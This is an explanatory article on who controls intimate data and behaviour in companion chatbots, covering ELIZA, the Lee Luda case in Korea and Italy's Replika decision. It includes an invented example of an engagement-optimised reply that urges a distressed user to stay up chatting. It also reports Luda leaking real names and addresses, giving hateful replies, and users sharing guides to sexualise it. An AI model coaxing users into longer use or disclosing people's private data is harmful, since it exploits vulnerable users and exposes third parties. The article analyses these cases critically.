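# Data governance and value alignment in companion chatbots: who controls intimate user data and system behaviour

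## How a companion chatbot stores conversations and gets its character

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system designed or widely used for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid or Nomi.ai. The provider (the company that runs the service) stores what people tell the chatbot and decides how it behaves. Data governance is the set of rules and practices that determine what data a provider collects, who may use them, for what purposes, and how long the provider keeps them. Value alignment means making a system's behaviour follow chosen aims and limits, but the term does not specify whose aims they are. The two are connected in companion chatbots because a provider can use private conversations to shape the system's replies.

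Companion chatbots are hard to separate clearly from other chatbots. Holohan and Müller (2024), in *Beyond humanism*, observe that the line between companion and mental health chatbots often depends on marketing and regulation, since a company can launch a companion without the approval that a treatment product needs. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as companions. *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data*, an explainer from the US campaign group Center for Humane Technology, cites a ranking in Harvard Business Review that put "therapy/companionship" first among the uses of generative AI in 2025. That ranking came from online posts about AI, so it reflects what people write about and is weak evidence of how often they do it. The products have become more alike, however. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, document how the large assistants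 have gained memory of past conversations and selectable voices and personalities.

### ELIZA and the accusation of spying

User data and system behaviour were both already at issue in the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that users typed at a terminal connected to a mainframe that many people shared. The program scanned each sentence from left to right, looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords and applied a rule attached to the keyword it found. For example, it could respond to "My mother takes care of me" with "Who else in your family takes care of you".

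Weizenbaum kept those rules in a script, separate from the part of the program that handled the conversation. He did this so that the same program could chat about a different topic when loaded with a different script, according to Berry (2023) in *The Limits of Computation*. The script also set the character, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of restoring the original program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly appear to know almost nothing about the world.

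Joseph Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage that Holohan and Müller reprint, that his secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Another time, he suggested rigging the system so that he could examine all the conversations people had had with it, say overnight, and was accused of wanting to spy on their "most intimate thoughts". Weizenbaum took this as evidence that people were treating the computer as a person. Holohan and Müller are sceptical, because users can know that they are typing to a machine and still form a relationship with it. The accusation fits their reading at least as well as his, since it was directed at Weizenbaum, who would have read the conversations.

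Weizenbaum controlled ELIZA's script and could have given himself access to its conversations, roughly as a provider can today. What the systems record has changed far more than who controls them. Weizenbaum would have had to rig his system to collect conversations, and ELIZA retained very little and stored no conclusions about the user. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes its one form of memory, in which a reserved keyword made the program save a reworded copy of the user's sentence that it could return later after the words "EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR".

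### The path of one message

Suppose a user, Mina, opens a companion app on Sunday night and types, "I can't face work tomorrow. You're the only one I can talk to." The details vary by provider, but her message usually takes much the same route.

The app encrypts the message and sends it to the provider's server. Encryption stops outsiders on the network from reading it, but the server normally has to decrypt it because the language model needs the plain text. Messaging services such as Signal give stronger protection because only the people in the conversation hold the keys. On the phone, anyone who can unlock the app can read the chat. Deleting the chat clears it from that screen.

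On the server, software combines the character's instructions, any notes about Mina, part of the recent conversation and her new message into one longer text. Engineers with the right permissions can read this text, and fragments of it sometimes remain in technical logs after a later deletion.

The server then sends the whole text to the model. Some providers run their own model. Others rent one from another company, which then receives Mina's earlier messages and the notes about her as well as the two new sentences. Whether that company keeps a copy, and who there may read it, depends on its contract with the provider. When Mina deletes something, that copy is deleted only if the provider has arranged for it. Producing a reply does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so at the next message the model starts again from whatever text the server supplies.

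*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that a chatbot can keep up a relationship only if it stores the private information that users provide. The provider's log holds Mina's message with her account, the time and the reply. Authorised employees, investigators with a legal order and anyone who breaks in can read it. Deleting the chat may erase the entry or merely hide it from Mina. Even if the entry is erased, backups can hold the text until they expire, and a lawsuit can oblige the provider to preserve it. Berrick and Gray caution that deletion may be ineffective or may cover only some categories of interaction data.

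Many services also produce a memory summary, a set of short notes that the server can add to later conversations. Berrick and Gray give the example of Meta AI, which can record that a user is vegan after the user mentions it in a chat about breakfast. Mina's summary might read "Dreads her job. Has few friends." The second note is an inference, since Mina never said she has few friends. Such inferences are where present systems differ most from ELIZA, which stored only the user's own words in altered form. Staff can read the summary much as they can read the log, and some services let the user view and edit it. Because the summary is a separate record, it can remain after the original chat is deleted, and the chatbot may bring up Mina's job a month later.

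A safety filter, often a smaller model, scores the message and the draft reply for signs of self-harm, sexual content involving minors and other things the provider prohibits. A high score can block the reply. It can also send a copy of the conversation to an employee or contractor to read, and the provider may keep that copy after the user deletes the original. Reviewers may also read unflagged conversations to rate the quality of replies. They often see the text without the account name, but Mina could still be identified if she mentions her employer or street. If she deletes a conversation, the reviewers' copy is deleted only if the provider kept a link between that copy and her account.

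Mina's message may finally end up in a training set. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, states that Character.AI, Replika and others train and fine-tune their models on users' chats. Its explainer does not give evidence for each provider, but the Italian data protection authority later examined Replika's data flow in detail. Before training, engineers and labelling contractors can read the set, and the provider can still remove Mina's message. Training on her two sentences changes the model's parameters very slightly, and this change is mixed with the effects of a great many other messages. Deleting the chat does not reverse it, so the provider would have to retrain the model without her data or apply "unlearning" techniques, whose thoroughness is hard to verify.

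### What sets the behaviour

The reply Mina receives depends on several layers. The first is a base model, a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Without further training, it tends to continue a text instead of answering it. Fine-tuning trains it on selected examples, such as supportive conversations, until it responds in a similar way. A provider may add a reward model, a second model trained to score replies. The provider can generate several candidate replies and send the one with the highest score, or use the scores to train the chatbot itself. The scores depend on the reward model's training data, which may be people's ratings of helpfulness or, as at the companion app Chai, signs of engagement, meaning how long and how often people use the service.

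The server also adds character instructions to every exchange, as ordinary text. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Opus 4, which Berrick and Gray quote, tell the model never to open by praising the user's question: "It skips the flattery and responds directly." Users write instructions too. Character.AI hosts characters its users have created, and Google lets people make custom versions of its assistant with a line such as "you're my running coach". These instructions serve the same purpose as ELIZA's script, but less reliably, because they make some replies more likely than others, whereas Weizenbaum's rules fixed the form of the output.

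The table changes or highlights one layer at a time while Mina's message stays the same. All the replies are invented.

| Layer | Who usually decides | What Mina receives |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without further training | The company that trained the model | "I've already called in sick twice this month." (The model continues her text.) |
| Fine-tuning on supportive conversations | The provider or its model supplier | "That sounds heavy. What worries you most about tomorrow?" |
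| Reward model that favours long conversations | The provider | "Then stay up with me. Tell me everything, from the beginning." |
| Instructions for a gruff sea captain | The provider, or the user who wrote the character | "I've served under worse masters than yours. Out with it." |
| Memory | The provider, with some control for the user | "Is this about the review with your manager?" |
| Safety filter tuned to catch any hint of despair | The provider, sometimes under a legal duty | The number of a crisis line, in place of the captain's reply |
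| Product rule on free accounts | The provider | "You have reached tonight's limit. Subscribe to continue." |

Mina cannot tell from the screen which layer produced a given reply. "Then stay up with me" might come from the reward model, from a character author's request for a possessive lover, or from a provider's fine-tuning on romantic fiction. An outside examiner who had only transcripts could not tell either. To find out, the examiner would need the instructions, the training examples and the scoring data, all of which the provider normally holds.

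Calling a companion chatbot "aligned" therefore means little without saying with whom. Mina wants comfort tonight, and on reflection she may also want sleep and a friend to call. The provider wants her to come back and perhaps subscribe, but it also wants to avoid harm that would damage its reputation or get it sued. The sea captain's author, who may know neither Mina nor the provider, wants the captain to stay in character. The public has an interest in how such systems treat children and people in crisis, which it can pursue mainly through law. These aims often coincide. Berrick and Gray report that providers build personalised systems primarily because users ask for them, but also recognise that personalisation increases engagement and session length. When the aims conflict, the provider has the most control because it can override the author's instructions and reset the user's memory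 settings, while neither the author nor the user can change the reward model.

### Privacy towards the chatbot and towards the company

Chiu and Foote (2026), of Purdue University, interviewed fifteen adults in February and March 2025, ten of whom used Replika as their main companion. They drew on social media research to distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns what other people in a conversation learn and do with it, from vertical privacy, which concerns the company or government behind the channel. When two friends message each other on a platform, the friend and the platform are separate parties, but a companion chatbot is itself part of the company's system, so a single message raises both concerns.

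Most participants felt safe with the chatbot because it had no link to their friends or family and could not gossip. Several said that its friendly manner and its memory led them to share more than they had intended. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises consistent experimental findings that people had fewer privacy concerns about chatbots they perceived as more humanlike. Attitudes towards the company ranged from trust through resignation to suspicion. Four participants used false names, four withheld photographs and one kept a separate email address. One participant thought that plain text was harmless because nobody could trace it back to them. This is too optimistic, because the log is stored alongside an account and people describe their jobs and families in it.

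Few participants believed they could take back anything they had shared. One assumed that the provider would keep a copy of any deleted chat. Yet several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it holding too many, because the stored history made the companion theirs. A right to erase everything therefore suits these users poorly, and Chiu and Foote recommend controls that let people keep, revise or withhold particular memories. Their sample consisted of active, engaged users, and people who had left a service over privacy might have ranked the risks differently.

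### Three terms from European law

Much of the vocabulary used in disputes about such records comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is legally responsible for that use. For Mina's messages, this is normally the provider. A company that runs the model only on the provider's instructions is a processor and has narrower duties, but it becomes a controller if it decides to train its own models on her messages.

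A controller must have a legal basis for each use of personal data. The regulation lists six, including contract, consent and legitimate interest. A provider might rely on its contract with Mina to produce a reply but still need a different basis to put her message in a training set.

Special-category data are data that the regulation treats as especially sensitive, including data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. A controller may not use them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Users of companion chatbots disclose their sexual orientation and suicidal thoughts in ordinary conversation, so a provider that stores whole chats will almost certainly hold such data, even if it did not ask for them.

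## Lee Luda: a chatbot built from other people's private messages

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, built the companion chatbot Lee Luda (also romanised as Iruda) from private conversations it had gathered through apps that analysed people's relationships. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), had to decide whether the company could reuse the messages for this purpose, and penalised it in April 2021. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, this was the first time the commission had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay damages.

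### From relationship advice to a chatbot

Oh recounts in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that Scatter Lab started in 2011 and released several apps that analysed conversations. Two of them, Science of Love and Text At, took in messages from KakaoTalk, a messaging service that more than 90% of South Koreans use. Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* that Science of Love users supplied a chat log and paid for an estimate of the affection it showed. People who wanted to know whether someone liked them therefore had a reason to hand over their messages.

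The apps' users had no comparable reason to supply messages for a chatbot. Park (2021), a partner at a Korean law firm, explains in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* that the apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the purposes of collection, and that Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. On that basis, the company used the messages to develop and run Luda between February 2020 and January 2021.

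Luda opened on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The regulator found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 app users. It also found that the company had collected data about roughly 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent: 48,000 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 as users of Luda itself. The children are therefore not simply a subset of the 600,000 app users.

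### How Luda chose its replies

Scatter Lab trained a language model on all 9.4 billion messages and stored about 100 million sentences from them, written by women in their twenties, in a separate reply database. Luda answered by selecting one of the stored sentences. The regulator's findings, as the Future of Privacy Forum and Park both report them, describe no other source of replies, so on those findings Luda did not compose its own. The trained model was presumably used to select the stored sentence that best suited the conversation.

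If a user typed "I failed my exam," the model might have picked "Come over, I'll cook for you" as its reply. This exchange is invented, but under this design any such reply would have been a sentence that a real woman had once typed to someone else. Scatter Lab shaped Luda's character largely by choosing whose sentences to store. Unlike ELIZA's script, which Weizenbaum wrote himself, Luda's lines came from women who did not know that they were supplying a chatbot with its character.

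This design explains how one set of data could produce both leaks and abuse. Oh reports that Luda's replies disclosed real names, bank accounts and home addresses down to the apartment number. A generative model can reproduce such details if it has memorised them in training, but a retrieval system doesn't need to memorise them, because it can send a stranger a stored sentence that contains an address.

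Contemptuous sentences could reach users the same way. An Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post quoted one reply that Luda "despised" gay people and another that it would "rather die" than live with a disability. Oh adds that the words "lesbian" and "pregnant woman" drew hostile answers. A model that has learned what people are likely to write in private can reproduce their prejudices unless the provider filters the sentences or trains the model to avoid them. The company also stored each sentence separately, so a remark a woman had made as a joke, or quoted to mock it, could come back as Luda's own opinion.

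Some of the trouble began with Luda's users. On 30 December, a week after the launch, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on a male-dominated forum, and guides circulated on how to make it respond to sexual commands. Scatter Lab issued a defensive statement on 8 January. According to Oh, the company did not change the conversation algorithm until users pointed out the hate speech, and it suspended the service on 11 January, after the privacy allegations had spread. Retrieval probably made the misuse of private messages easier to notice, because real details appeared on the screen unchanged. Outsiders have less evidence when a system generates new text, as in the later doubts about how Character.AI built its models.

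### What the regulator decided

On 28 April 2021, the PIPC announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and imposed a 55.5 million won surcharge and 47.8 million won in fines, a total of 103.3 million won (about US$92,900). Several of the violations predated the chatbot. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the two apps had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent. They had also kept the data of members who had left, and had neither destroyed nor stored separately the data of people inactive for more than a year.

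The central question about Luda itself was whether the phrase "new service development" told users enough. The commission decided that it did not, because users could not have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would use their KakaoTalk conversations. According to Park, the commission also reasoned that users could hardly be taken to have agreed to a new service that might reveal what they had written to other people. Civic groups had objected more broadly in January, arguing that the law requires separate consent to each item, which the phrase "by logging in, you agree" cannot provide (Choi, *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*).

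The ruling did not ban training chatbots on private messages. Under the commission's reasoning, a company might be allowed to do so if it described the chatbot plainly and asked for separate consent, at least for its own adult users. This outcome was not obvious at the time. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said the experts it consulted had disagreed and the debate had been more intense than ever before.

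From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab also posted AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names at the level of a district or neighbourhood, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. Korean law forbids companies to give third parties pseudonymised data (data with identifying details removed or replaced) that still contains information that can be used to identify someone. The commission held that Scatter Lab had broken this rule by making the messages public.

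Scatter Lab had admitted much of this in January. As Cho reports in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the company said that its automatic filter had missed some names. Twenty-two names in 1,431 messages is about one name per 65 messages. At the same rate, a database of 100 million sentences would contain about 1.5 million names. This estimate is very rough, because the GitHub messages were a small internal test sample and may not have been typical, but it shows how much a fairly good filter can miss at that scale.

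The penalties came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 app users. In 2023, South Korea raised the maximum surcharge for such violations from 3% of the revenue related to the violation to 3% of total revenue, excluding any revenue the company proves is unrelated, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). A young company whose chatbot had run for less than three weeks would have had little revenue related to the violation, so the old limit would have been low.

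### The defences of pseudonymised data and research

In January 2021, Scatter Lab maintained that its consent procedure raised no legal issue and that the data were no longer personal. In a statement reported by Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company said the reply database had been de-identified and held only independent sentences. It also argued that the model could not leak anything because it stored what it had learned as "vector values" (lists of numbers).

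The argument about vectors applied only to the model. The reply database stored sentences as text, which Luda sent to users. Splitting conversations into single sentences makes it harder to reconstruct someone's life, but a sentence that contains a telephone number still reveals that number.

The argument about pseudonymised data had more legal support. Korean law allows companies to use such data without consent for statistics, scientific research and the preservation of records in the public interest. Park reads this exception as covering the development of new services. If Scatter Lab had met the exception's conditions, its weak login consent might not have mattered. But the commission found that the company had trained its model without deleting or encrypting the names, telephone numbers and addresses in the messages. Ruling on the users' lawsuit in 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court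 likewise rejected the claim that the data were sufficiently pseudonymised. It also rejected the claim that the training was "scientific research", according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

Park objects that the standard is hard to meet, because it is practically impossible to find every personal detail in ordinary writing and a company cannot easily tell how much removal would be enough. He suggests that the authorities should not punish a company that misses something without intent or gross negligence. This concern is reasonable for a company that has made a serious attempt to remove personal details, but it does little to defend Scatter Lab, which was found to have taken no such measures before training.

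Users have little say over whether a company relies on the exception. According to Chambers, South Korea's Supreme Court held in 2025 that the right to have a company stop processing one's data does not extend to pseudonymisation. If a company removes identifying details properly and its purpose counts as research, users may be unable to stop it from training a chatbot on their private messages.

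### People who had never used the apps

Every KakaoTalk log contains messages from at least two people. Oh points out that Scatter Lab had, at most, the consent of the person who uploaded the log. The other person had no way of knowing that the company held the conversation. A woman whose boyfriend had once paid for an analysis could therefore have supplied some of Luda's sentences without having heard of Science of Love. The figure of 600,000 includes only app users, so Scatter Lab certainly held messages from more people than that.

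According to Cho, the consent of users' conversation partners was one of the main issues when the controversy broke in January 2021. However, none of the violations that Jo lists depends on their consent. The commission could decide the case on the users' defective consent alone, which left open whether valid consent from one person would have been enough for a conversation between two.

The uploader's consent is arguably not enough, because they can make choices about their own words but have no obvious authority to license someone else's for a commercial product. However, a rule that required everyone's consent would make it unlawful to show an adviser a letter from a friend, which people do all the time. One could distinguish the analysis, which the uploader sought for their own use, from the chatbot, which distributed their partner's sentences to strangers. The chatbot exposes the partner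 to much more harm and offers them nothing in return.

People who are only mentioned in messages are in an even weaker position. If a couple discussed a friend's illness, the friend would probably never learn that the messages existed. Scatter Lab offered to delete data for users who asked, but a partner or friend would first have had to know that it had been collected. The only protection likely to work for them was careful removal of identifying details, including descriptions as well as names. Every companion chatbot has this problem, since users talk about their families and colleagues. Luda differed because Scatter Lab had also collected the other person's side of the conversation.

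### Discarding the model and keeping the source

On 15 January 2021 Scatter Lab announced that it would discard Luda's entire database and conversation model once the investigations had finished. Discarding the model as well as the messages would also remove whatever the model had learned from them.

The promise did not cover the original KakaoTalk collection. Scatter Lab would delete messages from Science of Love and Text At only for users who requested it, although many users had demanded that it destroy all of the data. A company that still holds the source data can train another model, so the public had to rely on Scatter Lab's assurance that it would not use the deleted users' data again.

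Kang reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 of the people affected had applied to join a lawsuit by the evening of 21 January, and that the claimants wanted a court to preserve both the original collection and the reply database. They feared that they could not prove their losses once the company had destroyed the evidence. An independent custodian could have met both this demand and the demand for deletion by holding a sealed copy while the company lost access to the data.

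Scatter Lab chose to discard the model. Published accounts of the 2021 decision mention corrective orders but no order to destroy it. In January 2025, however, the commission announced that it had ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers had enough money for their purchases (PIPC, 2025). Alipay had built the model on data from Kakao Pay, whose users had not consented to the transfer.

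Scatter Lab published ethical guidelines in early 2022 and replaced them that August with a checklist it wrote with a research institute, academics, lawyers and civic organisations. It released a second version of Luda late that year. Oh notes that the company quoted affectionate messages from users who had missed the first version, one of whom had written, "Luda, you're the one who gives me courage." Discarding the first model had protected the people whose messages were in the data, but these users felt they had lost a friend.

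### Damages for the people who sued

The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users on 12 June 2025, more than four years after Luda's suspension. It found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent and awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025). Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal.

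Korean data protection law provides no class action for damages, although press reports call the lawsuit one. People have to bring their own claims, separately or together, and those who don't will receive nothing from the judgment. If the number of claimants stayed near 300, the maximum award for all of them would be about 120 million won, only slightly more than the regulator's penalties. Paying the minimum to all 600,000 app users would cost 60 billion won.

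## Replika before the Italian data protection authority

Scatter Lab turned private KakaoTalk messages into lines for a chatbot that the senders had never heard of. Luka Inc., the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika, used people's conversations with Replika to improve it, which is less obviously wrong. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, restricted the service in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. The Garante left open whether Luka could lawfully train its model on users' conversations, but its decision describes in unusual detail how a companion provider uses what people tell its chatbot.

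### From an urgent order to a fine

Luka launched Replika in 2017 and marketed it as a "virtual friend" that could improve people's emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Users could set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante began investigating on its own initiative after press reports and preliminary checks of the service, according to its full decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

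On 2 February 2023 the authority's president issued an urgent order that temporarily restricted Luka's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. The order cited risks to children, who could receive replies unsuitable for their age. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order in effect took Replika offline in Italy, and Luka blocked the app and website there. Luka had 20 days to report how it was complying or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, according to Allen & Overy's *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot*.

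Luka asked the Garante to lift the restriction on 31 March and again on 26 April, and the two sides met at a hearing on 31 May. On 22 June 2023 the authority suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to:

1. show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered and before they used the service;
2. put an age gate on every registration page;
3. add a cooling-off period, so that a minor who had just been refused could not simply enter another date of birth;
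4. give users in Italy an easy way to object to the use of their data and to obtain access, correction or deletion;
5. submit a plan for keeping out people under 18, possibly by analysing their language;
6. submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies, so that Replika would not repeat them.

The first four conditions had a deadline of 28 July 2023. Only the last condition dealt directly with the chatbot's replies to users. None of the conditions restricted training, although a user could in principle have exercised the right to object to it.

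Luka replied on 14 July that it had met all six requirements. In February 2024 the Garante opened formal proceedings over possible breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation. Luka neither answered the charges nor asked for a hearing, so its side of the case comes from the letters it had sent in 2023.

### Two uses of the same conversations

In a letter of 8 May 2023, Luka told the authority that it used conversations in two ways. In the first, which it called "Chatbot Interaction", the model analysed each message a user sent and generated a reply based on the latest messages in the conversation. The database used for this could also hold basic profile information, conversation topics, and the preferences or interests the user had selected.

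The other use was "Model Development", which meant fine-tuning the language model underneath the chatbot. Luka drew on the database of everything people had sent through the chat, but said that it took only three things from it:

- "Reactions", which users could give to a reply if they wished ("like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive");
- "Feedback", a rating of the conversation as "happy", "neutral" or "sad";
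- "Snippets", small parts of conversations that gave the context for the other two.

The snippets were included because developers can learn little from a "love" reaction without seeing what the user reacted to. Luka said it removed personal identifiers from the snippets and shuffled them randomly.

Through Model Development, private conversations could change Replika's behaviour. Users supplied the ratings, but Luka decided how to interpret them. A user might press "love" because a reply was kind, or because it agreed with something foolish. A "sad" rating after a conversation about a bereavement does not show that Replika answered badly. The decision does not describe how Luka weighed such signals against each other, so readers cannot tell from it how far the model was learning to please people and how far to help them.

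Luka also trained its models on open-source safety data and built filters to recognise words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter detected these, the model could change the subject or offer self-help resources. Human reviewers helped assess the model and develop the filters. Luka had also closed sexually explicit conversations to new users. The company said it did not use conversations for advertising and shared them only with essential service providers bound by confidentiality. It stored personal data in encrypted databases hosted by Amazon Web Services in the United States.

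### One snippet through the process

Suppose a user in Italy writes to Replika, "Paolo rang again from 0123 456789. I can't be the island's only vet and the mayor's ex-wife as well." Replika answers, "You're allowed to be tired of both." She presses "love" and later rates the conversation "sad". The exchange is invented, but the table follows the steps Luka described to the Garante.

| Step | What Luka said it did | What could happen to the vet's message |
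|---|---|---|
| Collection | Automated tools captured reactions, ratings and snippets in real time and sent them to Luka's servers | The exchange arrives together with "love" and "sad" |
| Pre-processing | Luka removed names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers and identification numbers, and shuffled the snippets | "[Name] rang again from [number]. I can't be the island's only vet and the mayor's ex-wife as well." |
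| Labelling | Luka labelled the cleaned data | Someone, or a program, marks it as "stress at work" |
| Analysis and development | Luka assessed the model, looked for patterns and developed filters | The reply counts as an example of sympathy that a user loved |
| Testing and validation | Luka tested the model against criteria set in advance | Luka checks how the revised model handles similar messages |

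The name and telephone number have been removed, but anyone who lives on the island will still recognise the author. A stranger could probably find her too by comparing a register of vets with a list of mayors. The snippet also discloses something about the mayor, who may never have used Replika and whose name was never in it.

Shuffling gives some protection by making it harder for a reader to collect all the vet's snippets, put them in order and follow the story of her divorce. However, it leaves the words inside each snippet unchanged, just as telephone numbers remained readable after Scatter Lab split conversations into single sentences. Luka also cannot separate the message from the "love" reaction, because the snippet's purpose is to explain that reaction.

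Luka itself could find her most easily. While the original conversation was still in its database, an employee with access could search for "the island's only vet" and reach her account. Mina's earlier message, "I can't face work tomorrow", would be much harder to trace because so many people type something like it. A program that removes only names and numbers treats the two messages alike, although the one about the vet points to a single person and the other is nearly harmless.

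A more careful process would replace "the island's only vet" with something like "a professional in a small community", or throw out unusual snippets. Both methods remove unusual details, which are part of what a model needs to respond to people's actual lives. Luka said it used aggregation as well as randomisation. Aggregation works well for ratings, which a company can reduce to counts, but text used as a training example has to remain readable.

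Under the regulation, data are personal if someone could identify the individual by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. The regulation covers pseudonymised data and excludes only anonymous data. By this test, the vet's snippet remains personal data, certainly while Luka holds the original chat and probably afterwards.

### How well Luka's legal position holds up

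Luka relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for Chatbot Interaction. This is convincing for generating replies but less so for storing the data for long periods. Luka told the Garante that it kept these data for "a period sufficient" to allow a seamless conversation, which could mean almost any length of time when people expect a companion to remember them for years. The contract is also a poor basis for processing children's data, since a minor may lack the legal capacity to agree to it, and the Garante had ruled it out for minors from the start.

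For Model Development, Luka relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. To use this basis, a company must have a legitimate interest, the use of the data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. In its data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of its data use, Luka named legitimate interest but gave no argument on any of these three conditions.

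Luka could have argued for legitimate interest. A company has such an interest in a chatbot that recognises suicidal messages, and invented examples may be a poor substitute for what distressed people write. Luka also used only snippets. But people were talking to something they had set up as a therapist or a lover, and few of them would have expected labellers to read an extract. Users who pressed "love" were reacting to a reply, which hardly amounts to permission to copy the text around it. Luka could also have asked for volunteers. The case for legitimate interest is therefore reasonable for safety filters but considerably weaker for making the companion more appealing.

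People have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest, and Luka said users could object to any processing the service did not need. But the better the shuffling works, the harder it is to find and remove one person's snippets, so an objection would mostly protect the vet's future conversations.

Luka also maintained that it used no personal data for Model Development, because the de-identified data could not be associated with specific individuals. This claim can be reconciled with its reliance on legitimate interest, which a company needs only if it is processing personal data. Anonymising a personal conversation is itself a use of personal data, so Luka could have needed a legal basis for cleaning the snippets but not for training on the result. This works only if the cleaned snippets were anonymous, and removing five types of identifier would not have made them so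 in every case. Luka also kept users' data to create de-identified data, and the Garante noted that it gave no further details about this.

Luka's position was weakest on sensitive details. It told the authority that it did not collect special-category data, because users shared such details spontaneously, and that this sharing should count as explicit consent. But a provider that stores whole chats holds such data whether or not it asked for them, and explicit consent must refer to a specific purpose. A user who writes "I've stopped taking my antidepressants" wants a response and has not said whether the message may be used for training. Without valid consent, Luka would have had difficulty defending the use of such a message for either purpose.

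The Garante never ruled on this argument. It cited the article on special-category data in its urgent order of February 2023 but left it out of the charges a year later. This was a large omission, because Replika invites people to talk about their moods and love lives.

### What the authority found

The Garante assessed Luka's compliance as of 2 February 2023, the day of its urgent order. Any later improvements could affect what the authority ordered next, but not whether Luka had been in breach on that day.

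The authority found that Luka had failed to identify its legal basis for each use of data. The privacy policy then in force, dated July 2022, mentioned only the need to provide the service, the user's consent, and cases where Luka was "otherwise authorized" by data protection law. It linked none of these to a particular use and gave no basis for developing the model. Luka's impact assessment did separate the two uses, but it was undated and unsigned, so it could not prove that Luka had chosen its legal bases before February 2023.

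The Garante found that Luka had not identified in time its legal bases for processing Replika users' data. It expressly left open whether contract and legitimate interest would have been valid bases, so the Reuters report in Insurance Journal that Replika "lacked a legal basis" overstates the finding. Luka fixed the breach in February 2024 by publishing a policy that listed a basis for each use, and the authority required nothing more on this point. Requiring companies to identify their legal bases still has practical value, since users who do not know that a company relies on legitimate interest are unlikely to know that they may object.

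The authority also found that the privacy policy was not transparent enough. The policy was available only in English, although Luka offered the service in Italy. It did not distinguish between using data to answer users and using it to develop the model, and it gave no storage periods. It stated that children under 13 should not use the service, but did not make clear that the service was for adults only. It also misled users by suggesting that Luka made automated decisions about them, which Luka said it did not do.

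In its privacy policy, Luka asked users to consent to the transfer of their data to the United States. It then told the Garante that it made no transfer in the regulation's sense, because it collected the data directly from users. A transfer in that sense normally involves one organisation passing data to another outside the Union. The Garante accepted this explanation and held that the policy was misleading. The distinction could confuse ordinary users, since Luka stored their data on American servers.

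The authority found that Luka had no age checks in February 2023. The system asked for a name, an email address and a gender. Luka had claimed that its mobile app already contained an age gate, but it did not contest the finding once proceedings began. Replika also failed to block people who made it obvious that they were minors. The authority treated this as a breach of data minimisation, the rule that a company may process only the data it needs, because a service for adults does not need children's data.

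The authority dropped a related charge about children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not need a legal basis for processing that "presumably" did not take place. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that Luka had systematically processed minors' data. The authority also cited cases of self-harm to show how serious the failure was. The foreign press had linked these cases to the chatbot, and they had been brought before judicial authorities. The authority did not investigate them, so they support its concern about risk more than any conclusion about what Replika had caused.

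### What inspectors could test from outside

By April 2025 the Garante had tested the new age checks and found ways around them. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile and keep using Replika. A rejected user could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by using a browser's incognito mode and registering with a different email address, even one that didn't exist. Luka had written in July 2023 that it would analyse users' language to detect minors. In the tests, Replika reacted only when a user stated unmistakably that they were under 18, and then asked them to confirm that they were an adult.

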